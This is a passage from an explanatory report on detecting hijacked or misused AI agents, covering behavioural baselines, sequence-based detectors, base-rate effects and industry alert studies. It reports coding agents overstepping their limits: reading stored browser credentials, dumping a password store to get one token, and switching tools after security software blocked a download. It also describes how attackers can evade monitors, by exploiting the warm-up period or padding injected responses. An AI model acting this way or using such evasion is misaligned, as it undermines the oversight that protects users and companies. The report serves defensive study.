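Agreement between the baselines is still useful because each can make a different innocent explanation less likely. A high user score makes it less likely that the user always handles a lot of data, and a high agent score makes it less likely that the agent's job is to export records in bulk. But an analyst should treat the combined scores as a better description of one odd event, not as three independent pieces of evidence.

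In its guide, Salesforce similarly recommends that customers merge alerts that reflect the same behaviour, and suggests a weighted sum of their scores with weights that suit the customer. In the guide's example, Emma Martin's user account sets off four alerts: it processes too many rows, switches from lists of her own contacts to lists of everyone's, makes 11 requests in 58 seconds and opens a type of record it has never used. Evidence that does not depend on the amount of data, such as a login from an unfamiliar network, would be more convincing.

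### The first two weeks

A new agent has little history, so ordinary variation can look alarming. Suppose it reads 38, 40 and 42 records in its first three sessions. The mean is 40 and the standard deviation is 2, so a fourth session in which it reads 48 records has a *z*-score of 4. If the agent's long-run standard deviation is 8, that session's *z*-score should have been only 1.

Salesforce's team expects noisy results for about an agent's first 14 days, which it calls the warm-up period. It advises security operations centres to plan for this and never to show analysts these early alerts without a warning. Otherwise, false alarms will exhaust the analysts and they will stop trusting the detector.

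Two weeks seems a reasonable starting length for the baseline period, but *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* notes that no published study has worked out the best length for different agents and workloads. Microsoft says some anomaly rules in Sentinel, its security monitoring product, typically train for 7 to 21 days.

The number of sessions matters as well as the number of days. For data that follow a bell curve, the typical error in an estimated standard deviation, as a share of its true value, is about 1/√(2(*n* − 1)) after *n* sessions. After two weeks, an agent that runs once a day has 14 sessions and an error of about 20%, while one that runs 100 times a day has 1,400 sessions and an error of about 2%.

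The busy agent's history still covers only two weekends and perhaps no month-end, so its first quarterly report could look like theft. Salesforce recommends allowing for such cycles and suggests models that forecast several measures of activity together, with an alarm when the actual figure is well above the forecast. These models cannot forecast the agent's first quarterly peak unless someone configures the system to allow for it.

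A small company may find it harder than Salesforce to build a baseline, because it might run only five agents for a few sessions a week. *[un]prompted March 2026 Talks* raises the question of whether the method works without telemetry on Agentforce's scale. Pooling the agents' records would give a larger sample, but the baseline would be less specific to each agent.

An attacker can also exploit the warm-up period, because analysts discount alerts about a new agent and the baseline will include any existing misuse as normal. The user and organisation baselines can still help detect some misuse, because they may already have months of data when the agent starts work. Salesforce's team stresses profiling normal behaviour before an attack, which would mean recording a new agent under close supervision before it gets access to anything valuable. An agent whose job or underlying model changes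 may need a new warm-up period.

### From a score to an alert

In March 2026, the detector took 12 to 24 hours to find an anomaly because it processed sessions in batches. This is quick enough to start an investigation or look for other victims, but too slow to stop a theft that takes seconds.

Salesforce plans to keep the baselines in fast memory and score sessions while they are still running. If a score is extreme enough, the system would end the session, cancel the agent's credentials or lock the agent without waiting for an analyst. Before customers get this feature, one team will stage attacks on agents in a controlled setting, and the defenders will use the results to tune the detector. Errors will do more harm than they do now, because a mistaken shutdown interrupts a customer's business.

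Other detectors have similar delays. A Microsoft system learns each agent's normal activity and flags sudden increases in logins or access to unfamiliar resources, but all of its detections for agents run offline, after the event. Salesforce warns that some of its anomaly alerts for ordinary accounts can take hours, and recommends fixed rules for anything customers need to block immediately. A customer could cap the number of records an account may list and use the baseline to find thefts that stay under the cap.

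When the Agentforce detector raises an alert, it passes the measurements to a second AI agent, which explains in plain English why the session was unusual. The explanation is meant for customers who may have no training in security or statistics. The team kept the scoring simple for this reason, even though a more complex model might have been more accurate. A statement such as "This agent normally reads 40 records and today it read 88" is easy to check against the log. The second agent could still suggest the wrong reason for the increase, especially as it has only the measurements.

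### First-time rules and peer groups

A baseline can also be a list of everything the agent has done before. A first-time rule raises an alarm when the agent does something not on the list, such as reading a new table or contacting a new address. The rule needs no mean or standard deviation, and it can catch a theft too small to affect any count. It would have caught the GitHub theft if the agent had previously worked only in the public repository.

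The list can cover a longer or shorter period. According to Microsoft, Sentinel checks the past 180 days to determine whether a user is doing something for the first time, and the past 10 days to determine whether the action is uncommon for that user. A task done once a quarter would look new each time if the list covered only 10 days, but would still be on a 180-day list.

Some products apply such rules to agents. *Exabeam Agent Behavior Analytics* (Chelmo, 2026) describes alerts that fire the first time a user sets off an AI guardrail, a filter that checks for forbidden requests or outputs. Other versions take account of the user's department or organisation. Chelmo works for Exabeam, which sells the product, and gives no figures for how many attacks these alerts catch. The alerts also fire only if the guardrail detects something.

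First-time rules raise many false alarms when an agent is new or has varied work. In a Salesforce chart of users opening record types for the first time, the early months contain more of these events partly because there is less history to compare them with. The rules can also stop raising alarms too soon. If an analyst wrongly dismisses the first visit to a sensitive table, the rule treats the table as familiar and later visits raise no alarm. An attacker who wants only the data that the agent reads every day will never trigger the rule.

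Combining several first-time signals brings back the problem of dependent tests. Microsoft describes combining true-or-false signals, such as a new location, an uncommon internet provider and an unusual action, for both people's accounts and automated ones. If a company moves an agent to another cloud provider, its location and internet provider change together, so the second signal adds little evidence to the first.

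A detector can also compare an account with a peer group of similar accounts. Lin (2016), in *Who Do I Belong To?*, explains that when a user opens an application for the first time, a detector can lower the risk score if the user's peers often open it and raise the score if they don't. In the invented example, suppose the agent has just joined a group of agents that prepare contract renewals and read 85 ± 15 records per session. The session that scored 6 against the agent's own history scores 0.2 against the group. The most likely explanation may now be that someone gave the agent a renewal to prepare.

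The result depends heavily on who counts as a peer. Splunk can group accounts by similar behaviour or by data from a company's staff records and user directory. One of Microsoft's methods groups users who belong to the same security groups and so have similar permissions. Salesforce distinguishes ordinary users, heavy users, administrators and integration accounts, which are automated and tend to be steadily active around the clock. It also suggests resetting a baseline when someone's role changes.

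Agents have no staff records, so to compare them with their peers a defender would have to group them by tools, permissions or purpose. However, two agents with identical permissions can do very different work. Grouping by recent behaviour could make a hijacked agent look normal by placing it among agents it has started to resemble. Peer comparison also works poorly when an attack reaches the whole group, for example through a shared connector, because all the agents then change at the same time.

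For an agent with a narrow job, it probably makes sense to combine its own baseline with a first-time rule for sensitive data, and to use comparisons with peers mainly to explain an alert or to cover the warm-up period. Microsoft's Sentinel similarly compares an ordinary account with its own history, its peers and the whole organisation.

### What 60,000 prompts per alert measures

Salesforce's detector raises 30 alerts a day from 1.8 million prompts, or one alert per 60,000 prompts. This ratio, which *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* presents as a signal-to-noise ratio, measures the analysts' workload. It doesn't measure the detector's accuracy, because a program that picked 30 sessions at random each day would have the same ratio. Judging accuracy requires the detector's precision and recall.

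The ratio is also partly a choice, because the team recommends simulating different settings and adjusting the detector until it produces the number of alerts that analysts want. Raising the threshold would improve the ratio even if every additional session it excluded was an attack. At the time of the talk, the team was still developing a process for marking past alerts as right or wrong, so it was not yet measuring precision systematically.

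Thirty alerts a day across 55,000 tenants averages one alert per tenant about every five years. Many tenants may run no agents on a given day, since the platform has far more tenants than active agents. But even across only the 12,000 active agents, the average is one alert per agent about every 400 days. Real attacks might be that rare, or the detector might be missing most of them, and the alert rate alone is not enough to tell which.

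## Can the order of an agent's steps reveal what counts miss?

Salesforce's detector measures how much an agent reads and how sensitive the data are, so it can miss a theft that leaves both unchanged. Consider two invented sessions of a customer-support agent, each made up of the same four tool calls:

| Step | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search the help pages | Search the help pages |
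| 2 | Email an outside address | Read a private customer record |
| 3 | Read a private customer record | Email an outside address |
| 4 | Write an internal note | Write an internal note |

The agent sends the email before reading the record in session A and after reading it in session B, so only the email in session B can contain anything from the record. A detector that only counts calls receives the same numbers from both sessions, so no formula or threshold can help it tell them apart. Four different calls can occur in 24 orders, and in half of them the agent reads the record before it sends the email.

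Session B may still be harmless, for example if the customer asked for a copy of the record, but the order shows which sessions could have leaked it. *ChainWatch* gives a longer example, in which an agent lists its tools, behaves normally for a while, reads stored credentials and posts them to an outside address. It also cites an analysis in which 21 of 36 documented attacks on agents had four or more stages.

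### From Unix programs to agents

In 1996, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues tested this idea on ordinary software in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They described each program's normal behaviour by which system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system's kernel, tend to occur close together. In early experiments, this description stayed stable for standard Unix programs, and the researchers used it to detect several common intrusions involving a mail program and a printing program.

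Agents vary their steps far more than a mail program does, so a detector that accepted only one exact sequence would raise constant false alarms. A detector for agents has to learn which differences in order matter.

### How TraceAegis learns an agent's normal order

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a detector that needs only the agent's tool calls, their inputs and outputs, and their order, not the agent's prompts or reasoning. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record all the data the detector needs.

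One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry. The agent looks up the symptom keywords, asks for recommended departments and then opens the two departments' checklists in either order.

TraceAegis first puts each tool on a level that matches the earliest position at which it appears in any normal trace. The orthopaedics checklist comes third in some traces and the psychiatry checklist comes third in others, so both go on level three. The algorithm then adjusts the levels until every normal trace runs from the top level downwards without going back up.

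Next, it splits each trace into units that contain one tool from each level. The ankle patient's trace becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and one in psychiatry. This leaves far fewer patterns to learn. The agent can choose from 18 departments, so there are 306 possible sequences of two different departments, but 18 units cover them all.

A language model then reads each unit and writes a rule that links the agent's behaviour to the conditions that led to it, such as "knee pain" leading to orthopaedics. The model merges the rules for units with the same tool sequence, so the orthopaedics rule might cover both knee pain and arm pain. It is instructed to drop conditions that appear in only a few cases, so rare but genuine symptoms might later cause false alarms.

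TraceAegis splits a new trace in the same way and flags it if any unit has never appeared before. If all the units are familiar, a language model checks whether their conditions match the rules. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department has its steps in a normal order but fails this second check.

The grouping that prevents false alarms can also hide an attack. If the support agent normally emails first and reads the record afterwards, TraceAegis would flag session B. But if the agent's normal traces include both orders, TraceAegis puts both steps on the same level, and sessions A and B split into identical units. TraceAegis could then catch the theft only through its conditions, for example one covering who usually receives the emails.

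### How well TraceAegis did

Liu and colleagues built a dataset with two agents, the hospital agent and one that files purchase requests for a car manufacturer. Each has 1,300 harmless traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contain sequences that the agent had not produced before, either because a request fell outside its purpose, such as searching for sensitive files, or because a tool's response contained malicious instructions. The other half keep a familiar sequence but break its logic, for example by sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. Many of these look more like mistakes than attacks.

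The researchers ran TraceAegis with each of five language models and compared it with the same models judging the traces directly. The table gives the F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1.

| Language model | Hospital, model alone | Hospital, with TraceAegis | Purchasing, model alone | Purchasing, with TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
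| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

Most of the gain comes from higher recall. With GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught 93% of the purchasing anomalies, against 49% for the model alone. It also flagged more of the harmless traces, about 6% instead of 2%, judging by the published scores. On the hospital agent, the levels mattered more than the rules. Removing the levels lowered DeepSeek-V3's F1 score from 0.965 to 0.756, while removing the rules lowered it to 0.908.

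These results don't show that order reveals more than counts, because the researchers didn't test a detector based on counts. Such a detector might have done fairly well, since the average number of calls differed between the groups. Harmless hospital traces averaged 4.67 calls, the unfamiliar sequences 3.41 and the illogical ones 6.63.

The researchers also tried TraceAegis on an agent that a technology company uses to find vulnerabilities in code. The company's testers planted instructions in a configuration file that made the agent write its report before checking the code, or run a script where it would normally follow a link. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such anomalies. The paper gives no false positive rate for this test. The agent also follows a mostly fixed workflow, which suits this kind of detector.

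### Graphs, learned sequences and models that read the trace

Other detectors represent order as a graph. *SentinelAgent* (2025) maps the interactions between agents that work together and adds a language model to monitor for problems, but its evaluation is only qualitative. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) learns from the graphs of unattacked groups, gives each agent an anomaly score and cuts off agents whose score is too high.

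*Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) represents the calls within one session as a graph. The graph links each call to the next, and also links two calls when text from one call's response reappears in the other's arguments. In session B, this could connect the private record directly to the email. However, the matching skips responses longer than 1,000 characters, so it would miss the theft of a long document. It could also miss a record that the agent had reworded.

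Zavrak measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random harmless session. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best graph model reached 0.917, and a similar model without the graph reached 0.896, so the links between calls added little. A simpler method, boosted decision trees using a pooled summary of the text in each session's calls, did best with 0.975. But the dataset was a weak test of order, because its attacks mostly changed the contents of calls and responses rather than the choice of tools.

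In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a small neural network on 5,752 normal traces. The network compresses each sequence of steps into 128 numbers, then rebuilds the sequence from them. A poor reconstruction suggests an unusual order. The network also checks whether the steps suit the user's task. It takes 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics processor, compared with 557 to 735 for three commercial large language models. Its F1 score falls from 0.96 on traces of two to five steps to 0.87 on traces of 11 or more.

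A language model can also read the trace directly. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's open-source LlamaFirewall, gives a model the user's original request and the agent's steps so far, and the model judges whether the newest step serves an aim that did not come from the user. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested it on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection. The results depended heavily on the model used. AlignmentCheck flagged 17% of harmless runs with Llama 3.3 70B and 4% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. On a second benchmark, AgentDrift, it flagged 31% of harmless runs with Claude.

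| Study | Detector | Test data | Recall | False positive rate | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Two agents built for the test | 93–96% | 3–7% (calculated from its scores) | Language model calls for the rule check; no time given |
| Zavrak | Best graph model | 80 tasks in five domains | 77% | 11% | Mostly converting text to numbers; no time given |
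| Advani | Trajectory Guard | Normal traces altered by GPT-5 | 91% | About 5% (calculated from its scores) | 32 ms per trace |
| Abbasi and colleagues | AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo runs | 90% | 17% | One model call per step, on an H100 processor |

These rates come from different data, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. But they suggest that false alarms would be a problem for all four, because attacks are far rarer in real use than in these tests.

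A model that reads traces may also learn to flag any sequence that resembles theft. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2026) fine-tuned a model on mostly attack data. It labelled 10 of 15 harmless traces malicious, including one in which an agent queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report. Yet when an agent read a password file and sent it to an attacker's website, the model labelled this only "suspicious". With 30 test traces the rates are very uncertain, but the two cases show that the order "read, then send" does little by itself to distinguish theft from normal work.

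### Does the order itself help?

A better comparison holds the data constant and changes only the detector's inputs. Abbasi and colleagues came close to this on AgentDrift. A detector that used counts of each tool plus general features such as trace length had an AUROC of 0.879. A small neural network that also took the sequence of tools as input reached 0.936. Some of that gain may come from the network's greater flexibility, but the result is reasonable evidence that order helps.

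The sequence detector's advantage over the counting detector depended on familiar tools. When the researchers hid about half the tool names during testing, the advantage was gone. When they hid all the names, the sequence detector scored 0.674, below the counting detector's 0.787. The network's training data had included no unknown tools, so its output for them was arbitrary. Randomly hiding some tool names during training largely fixed this, with no loss of accuracy on familiar tools.

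Order did not help at the level of system calls. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions, averaging about 3,500 kernel events each. Four neural networks given the raw events scored between 0.517 and 0.578, and those that used the order did no better than those that ignored it. The lowest score came from a network that learns from harmless sessions to predict the next system call, a modern method related to that of Forrest and colleagues. A model given a short summary of each session, with totals, contacted addresses and temporary files, scored 0.836.

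These findings are compatible. A tool call such as "send email" has a clear meaning, and a session may contain only a few tool calls. Each one can produce hundreds of system calls, most of them routine, so the few that matter may be thousands of events apart. King and colleagues add that agent sessions are short and varied, unlike the long-running server programs that such methods were developed for. For now, it seems best to analyse the order of tool calls and only count system calls.

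### Were the attacks really unseen?

TraceAegis learns only from normal traces, so every attack is new to it in one sense. But its designers also created the test, which uses two kinds of abnormal trace that correspond to the detector's two checks. The test includes no attacker who knows the rules and tries to satisfy them. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors and found only one that included attackers who adapt to the detector.

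Advani used GPT-5 to create anomalies for choosing the alarm threshold and for much of the final test. Many were merely out-of-place steps, such as closing a music app halfway through a search for new songs. The detector also caught 86% of 3,802 attacked traces from a separate security benchmark, but that test could not measure false alarms because it had no harmless traces.

King and colleagues sorted their attacks into seven families, such as credential theft, and tested detectors on each family after training them on attacks from only the other six. One detector that used both kernel and application records had an AUROC of 0.988 on familiar families but 0.850 on unfamiliar ones. The best detector still reached 0.922 on unfamiliar families. So detectors can recognise some new kinds of attack, but less well than tests on familiar ones suggest. These detectors also learned from labelled attacks,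 which a company that starts with only its normal records won't have.

Moving a detector to a new environment can hurt its performance more. Abbasi and colleagues trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on AgentDojo, where all five scored between 0.473 and 0.520, about the same as guessing. One reason is that the detectors had learned quirks of the data. On AgentDrift, a detector based only on word frequencies scored 0.999, partly because the token "2026" was common in harmless traces and rare in attacked ones. On AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones.

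An attacker could exploit some of these quirks. Tool responses in the attacked AgentDrift traces tended to be short, and the sequence detector relied on this. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected response cut the detector's recall from 68% to zero.

AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. It checks each action against the user's request, which may relate more directly to what makes an action harmful than any learned sequence does. Meta had previously evaluated it on AgentDojo, so this score may be inflated.

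*AgentShield* (2026) reports a more hopeful result for trained detectors. It gives agents fake tools that no legitimate task requires, and treats any call to one as proof of an attack. A classifier trained on patterns in these runs, including whether the agent gathered data before writing, had no false positives among 525 harmless samples. It worked almost as well on agents that used different language models. But these tests varied the model or the language of the attack, which is a smaller change than switching to a benchmark with different tools.

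The agents in all these studies were less varied than deployed ones. The TraceAegis tests used three agents with largely fixed workflows. King and colleagues recorded one agent program for their main dataset and a second for a transfer test, where one detector's score dropped to 0.662. That detector had relied on the number of temporary files, which the first program always created and the second often did not. Deployed agents include general assistants whose users make widely varying requests, and none of these tests shows that a detector can learn a normal order of steps for them.

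### What a fair test requires

A convincing test of whether a detector can find unknown attacks would need several things that the published studies provide only in part:

- The researchers should keep whole families of attacks out of both training and the choice of threshold. Removing individual examples isn't enough if close relatives remain.
- The test should include tasks and tools that the detector has not seen, and report how many of the calls use familiar tools. When Zavrak let the same tasks appear in training and testing, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.640 to 0.898, because it could recognise the tasks.
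- Harmless traces should resemble the attacks in length, wording and shape. For every theft that reads a record and sends an email, there should be an ordinary report that does the same.
- A detector that uses only counts and one that uses only words should take the same test. If either does as well as the sequence detector, order was not responsible for the result.
- A second dataset, from other agents and other authors, should confirm the result. The researchers should also train a detector on that second dataset, to check that its attacks are detectable at all.
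- Some of the attackers should know how the detector works and try to evade it.

Sessions also need to be long enough to model behaviour. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) finds AgentDojo runs too short for this, at only three to five calls. The researchers joined 20 to 30 tasks into sessions of about 51 calls and gave each of twelve simulated users a different mix of work. They replaced one or two tasks with hijacked ones, or gradually shifted one user's work towards another's. These sessions are more realistic than the short runs, though real users' tasks depend on one another in ways that a random mixture doesn't reproduce.

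Some attacks span multiple sessions. Chu found no benchmark for these, but *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) now provides one. In one scenario, an attacker spreads four fragments of an attack across 24 sessions with an agent that manages software deployments. A detector that scores each session separately never processes the fragments in sequence, but searching the full log can recover the attack.

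## How many alarms about agents are real attacks?

In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. The share in a company's own records is probably well below 1%, so a detector that scored well in a test may raise mostly false alarms there.

### The base-rate problem

Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), derived this from Bayes' theorem. The base rate is the share of all events that are attacks, and precision depends on it as follows:

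precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a platform handles 1.8 million events a day and 18 of them are attacks, a base rate of one in 100,000. A detector that catches all 18 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events would raise about 1,800 false alarms a day. An analyst would open about 100 alarms for every attack, which is a precision of about 1%.

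Recall is already perfect, so improving it can't help. To get down to thirty alarms a day, Salesforce's figure, the detector needs a false positive rate below about 0.0017% (30 divided by 1.8 million). That limit would still allow all thirty alarms to be false. If the thirty are to include all 18 attacks, only 12 can be false, and the rate has to be below 0.0007%.

Axelsson's example was a small computer installation with 100,000 events a day and two intrusions. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, precision is 66%. If recall drops to 70%, precision only drops to 58%. But with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, there are 100 false alarms a day and precision is about 2%, even with perfect recall.

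These rates also depend on what counts as an event, so a vendor's false positive rate means little unless the vendor states the unit. Salesforce scores sessions, and a session can contain several prompts. If the average were ten (an invented figure), the platform would have 180,000 sessions a day, and thirty alarms would be a rate of 0.017%. That is ten times the rate per prompt, though the analysts would have the same thirty alarms to review.

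Published results for agent detectors show how quickly precision falls. *StepShield* (2026), a test of detectors for rogue agents, calculated the share of alarms that would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue, a rate the paper calls realistic. The share was 60% for a language model acting as judge and 9% for a set of fixed patterns. The table applies the formula to both detectors and to AlignmentCheck, the monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested.

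| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | Precision if 50% are attacks | If 2% are | If 0.1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StepShield's language-model judge | 95% | 5.6% | 94% | 26% | 1.7% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 90% | 17% | 84% | 10% | 0.5% |
| StepShield's fixed patterns | 86% | 78% | 52% | 2% | 0.1% |

The share of alarms that are real attacks, called precision, also depends on the kind of harmless work agents do. When 2% of sessions were attacks, Abbasi and colleagues' detector based on tool counts had a precision of 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each real attack it caught. Changing only how many of the harmless sessions resembled attacks moved its precision between 3.9% and 11.7%.

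Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security analyst will tolerate. Studies of power station and paper mill operators suggested that most stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Axelsson also repeats old advice that burglars should tackle an alarm system during the building's working hours, when staff are used to false alarms. An attacker who hijacks an agent that sets off alerts all day has the same advantage.

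### Why few alarms don't mean few missed attacks

As with Salesforce's alerts, the number of alarms measures only the analysts' workload. Thirty alarms a day on the platform with 18 attacks could include all 18 or none.

Checking how many unflagged events are harmless doesn't help either. Axelsson showed that this share stays close to 100% whatever the recall, because nearly all events are harmless. On the invented platform, 99.999% of unflagged events would be harmless even if the detector missed every attack, and 99.9995% would be harmless if it caught half of them.

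Analysts also cannot easily find the missed attacks by reading unflagged events at random. If all 18 were among those events, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 1% chance of including one. Analysts would have to read about 275,000 events for a 95% chance. In practice, a company has to estimate recall by staging its own attacks, and the estimate covers only the kinds of attack its staff thought of.

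### Ordinary agent work that looks like an intrusion

False positive rates also change when the harmless work changes, as it has on developers' computers. *When AI agents look like attackers*, a July 2026 study by the security company Sophos, examined which detection rules fired on actions started by AI coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, using seven days of June telemetry from the company's product for Windows machines. Most of the rules predate these agents, and some block the action as well as reporting it.

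| Rule | What the agent did | Why an intruder does it |
|---|---|---|
| Creds_3b | Decrypted browser data while automating a browser session | To steal saved passwords and logins |
| Creds_6a and Creds_2d | Ran Python programs that read stored credentials | The same |
| Exec_16a | Wrote commands with an unusual style of text formatting | To disguise a malicious command |
| Lateral_1b and Exec_5a | Downloaded an installer with tools built into Windows | To fetch malware without bringing a suspicious program |
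| Persist_2a | Wrote a script to the folder of programs that run at startup | To stay on the machine after a restart |

Sophos grouped the results by the purpose of the attack each rule was written to detect, and measured them by the number of machines affected. Among rules that block an action, those about access to credentials made up 56.2% of hits and those about running programs 28.8%. Creds_3b accounted for 42.6% of the credential hits and Creds_6a for 36.2%. Among rules that only record an action, 38.5% of hits were for hiding from defences and 34.0% for communicating with an attacker's server. Agents set off these recording rules by making network calls, starting other programs and writing commands in ways that intruders also use.

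An agent reads credentials because it has to log in on the user's behalf. In one case, a user had started Claude with an option that stops it from asking permission before it acts. Claude closed the user's browser, ran a script that opened the browser's stored credentials, and listed the logins saved in Windows. Sophos says that listing the Windows logins would have been enough on its own to get an analyst on a call.

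Installing a package means downloading a program and running it, which is also how an intruder brings in malware. When Codex needed Python, it made several attempts to download it, always from the official Python website. It first used certutil, a Windows tool that intruders often use for downloads because it is already on the machine, and Sophos blocked it. Codex tried again one second later with a different output path, made several more attempts about ten minutes after that, and then switched to another built-in tool, bitsadmin, which Sophos also blocked.

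When a command fails, an ordinary script normally stops or repeats it. Trying another method used to suggest that a person was running the commands, and that the person was probably an intruder if they were reading browser passwords. Coding agents now routinely try other methods. One blocked download can also generate several alerts, so counting alerts overstates the number of separate incidents.

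Sophos reported only percentages. It didn't say how many alerts or machines the study covered, or how many agent sessions triggered no alerts, so readers can't calculate a false positive rate. The study also didn't establish that all the activity was harmless. The script that Cursor tried to put in the startup folder had a name that suggested an ordinary application, but Sophos didn't have its contents. The company described the shift as not yet large and the study as a first pass.

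It also argued that some of these rules should keep firing, because dumping stored passwords is risky whoever does it. The Hacker News (2026) added that the same credential reads, downloads and startup scripts now come from harmless agents, attackers' own agents and agents that attackers have hijacked. To tell them apart, an analyst needs to know what the agent read beforehand and what its user asked for.

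### 73,000 alerts from Intezer's customers

*When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (Fishbein, 2026) reports that Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage (deciding which alerts deserve investigation), reviewed about 16.9 million security alerts from numerous companies. AI tools and agents were involved in about 73,000 of them, or 0.43%. The monthly number rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Elsewhere, the post describes growth as 18-fold in six months but doesn't give the dates.

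Intezer sorted the AI-related alerts by what had actually happened:

- **Noise, 94.1%:** legitimate activity that set off a rule, often one written before agents existed. The genuine installer for Claude Desktop triggered a ransomware warning at several companies.
- **Risks, 5.8%:** no attack, but a real exposure. One agent copied every secret in a Mac's password store to a temporary file because it needed a single token. Another program opened a tunnel from the developer's machine to the public internet.
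- **Real attacks, 0.02%:** about 15 alerts. None of these attacks came through a company's own agent. The main examples were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

None of the alerts in this sample involved a hijacked agent. Severity labels were little help. One rule at one customer produced 55% of all alerts rated critical, because a coding agent was setting up its working environment. Among the noisiest rules, 77% to 99% of alerts were harmless.

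These figures describe the precision of existing alarms. They don't show that hijacked agents are rare, because the rules were mostly designed to detect malware and intruders on a computer. The GitHub theft would probably have triggered none of them, as the agent used approved tools to read and write on a remote service. Classifying the alarms also takes judgement. Fishbein's discussion of real attacks includes a case where Cursor dumped the memory of a running program, a known way to steal passwords, although it was probably debugging.

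Intezer has a commercial interest in showing that most alerts aren't worth a person's time. Its product handled the alerts in the sample, closing 81.7% automatically, sending 5.4% to a human analyst and marking the rest for follow-up. It classified only 79.8% of the alerts as harmless, so it must have closed roughly 1,400 that it hadn't classified that way.

The company's accuracy figure is also hard to interpret. Another article from The Hacker News (2026) reports that Intezer's product reached 98% accuracy in a larger set of 25 million alerts. But if real attacks are 0.02% of AI-related alerts, a program that labelled every such alert "no attack" would be right 99.98% of the time. Recall, the share of real attacks that the product detects, would be far more informative.

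### Can security teams describe normal behaviour?

Sorting alerts like these is easier for a team that knows what its agents usually do. Abnormal AI, another security company, asked security professionals about this for a report it published on 5 November 2026. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46% said they were unable to establish safe baselines for agents. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the question was how effective the respondent's organisation was at establishing and maintaining such baselines. Nearly half answered "not at all", and about two in five answered "very" or "extremely".

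Few people chose anything in between, which is odd because teams would probably acquire this skill gradually. Some respondents may run one simple agent and others hundreds of varied ones, or they may have different ideas of what a baseline is. The survey recorded opinions without checking them against a detector's results.

Other answers suggest that organisations' confidence doesn't match their practice. About 72% of respondents said their organisation was better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human accounts than from people. Yet only about half kept baselines for each of the three kinds of non-human account in the survey, including agents, while 76% kept them for users' logins. To show why agents are difficult, one security chief described an AI tool that had been active for just 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A team might see the network traffic from such a session and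 still be unable to tell which agent produced it.

Abnormal AI sells products meant to address the problem the survey describes. *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the company announced a product for securing agents, built on its behavioural monitoring platform, about a month before the survey came out. The survey is reasonable evidence that many teams feel unprepared, but weak evidence of how well their baselines work.

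### Reducing false alarms without losing attacks

Narrowing the detection rules is the easiest way to reduce false alarms. Sophos has already adjusted Exec_16a to fire less often on commands that agents write, and Fishbein recommends starting with the noisiest old rules. It seems safer to exempt a specific harmless action, such as downloading the official Python installer, than everything a known agent does, because a hijacked agent keeps the same name and digital signature and would still be exempt.

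Behaviour alone is not enough even to recognise an agent. In a test in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), an agent and an ordinary program used the same script, shell and pattern of connections. Rules based on behaviour alone could only flag both or neither. A detector could tell them apart only by also checking whether the remote service was a language model.

Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured the drawbacks of several remedies in a simulated cloud company with about 415,000 events a day. The simulation included 26 types of attack, such as stolen sessions and the theft of model weights, along with harmless activity that resembled them. The attacks targeted ordinary infrastructure rather than AI agents, so the results are only a rough guide here. Stored signatures found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When Canale kept only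 the highest-scoring alerts, with a limit of 100 false alarms a day, those alerts found 1% of the attacks.

During tuning, the system learns which rules fire on harmless work and suppresses those rules. This made the alarms more manageable, but the tuned systems lost two thirds of their recall on types of attack that Canale had left out of the tuning. That is a serious drawback when the aim is to detect new attacks.

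**Correlating weak signals** means raising an alarm only when several minor oddities concern the same account or machine. Canale's recommended version gives each signal a weight *w* = *s* / (1 + *f*/10), where *s* is the signal's score from 0 to 1 and *f* is how many times a day its rule fires. Each new signal then updates the running risk *r* of the account:

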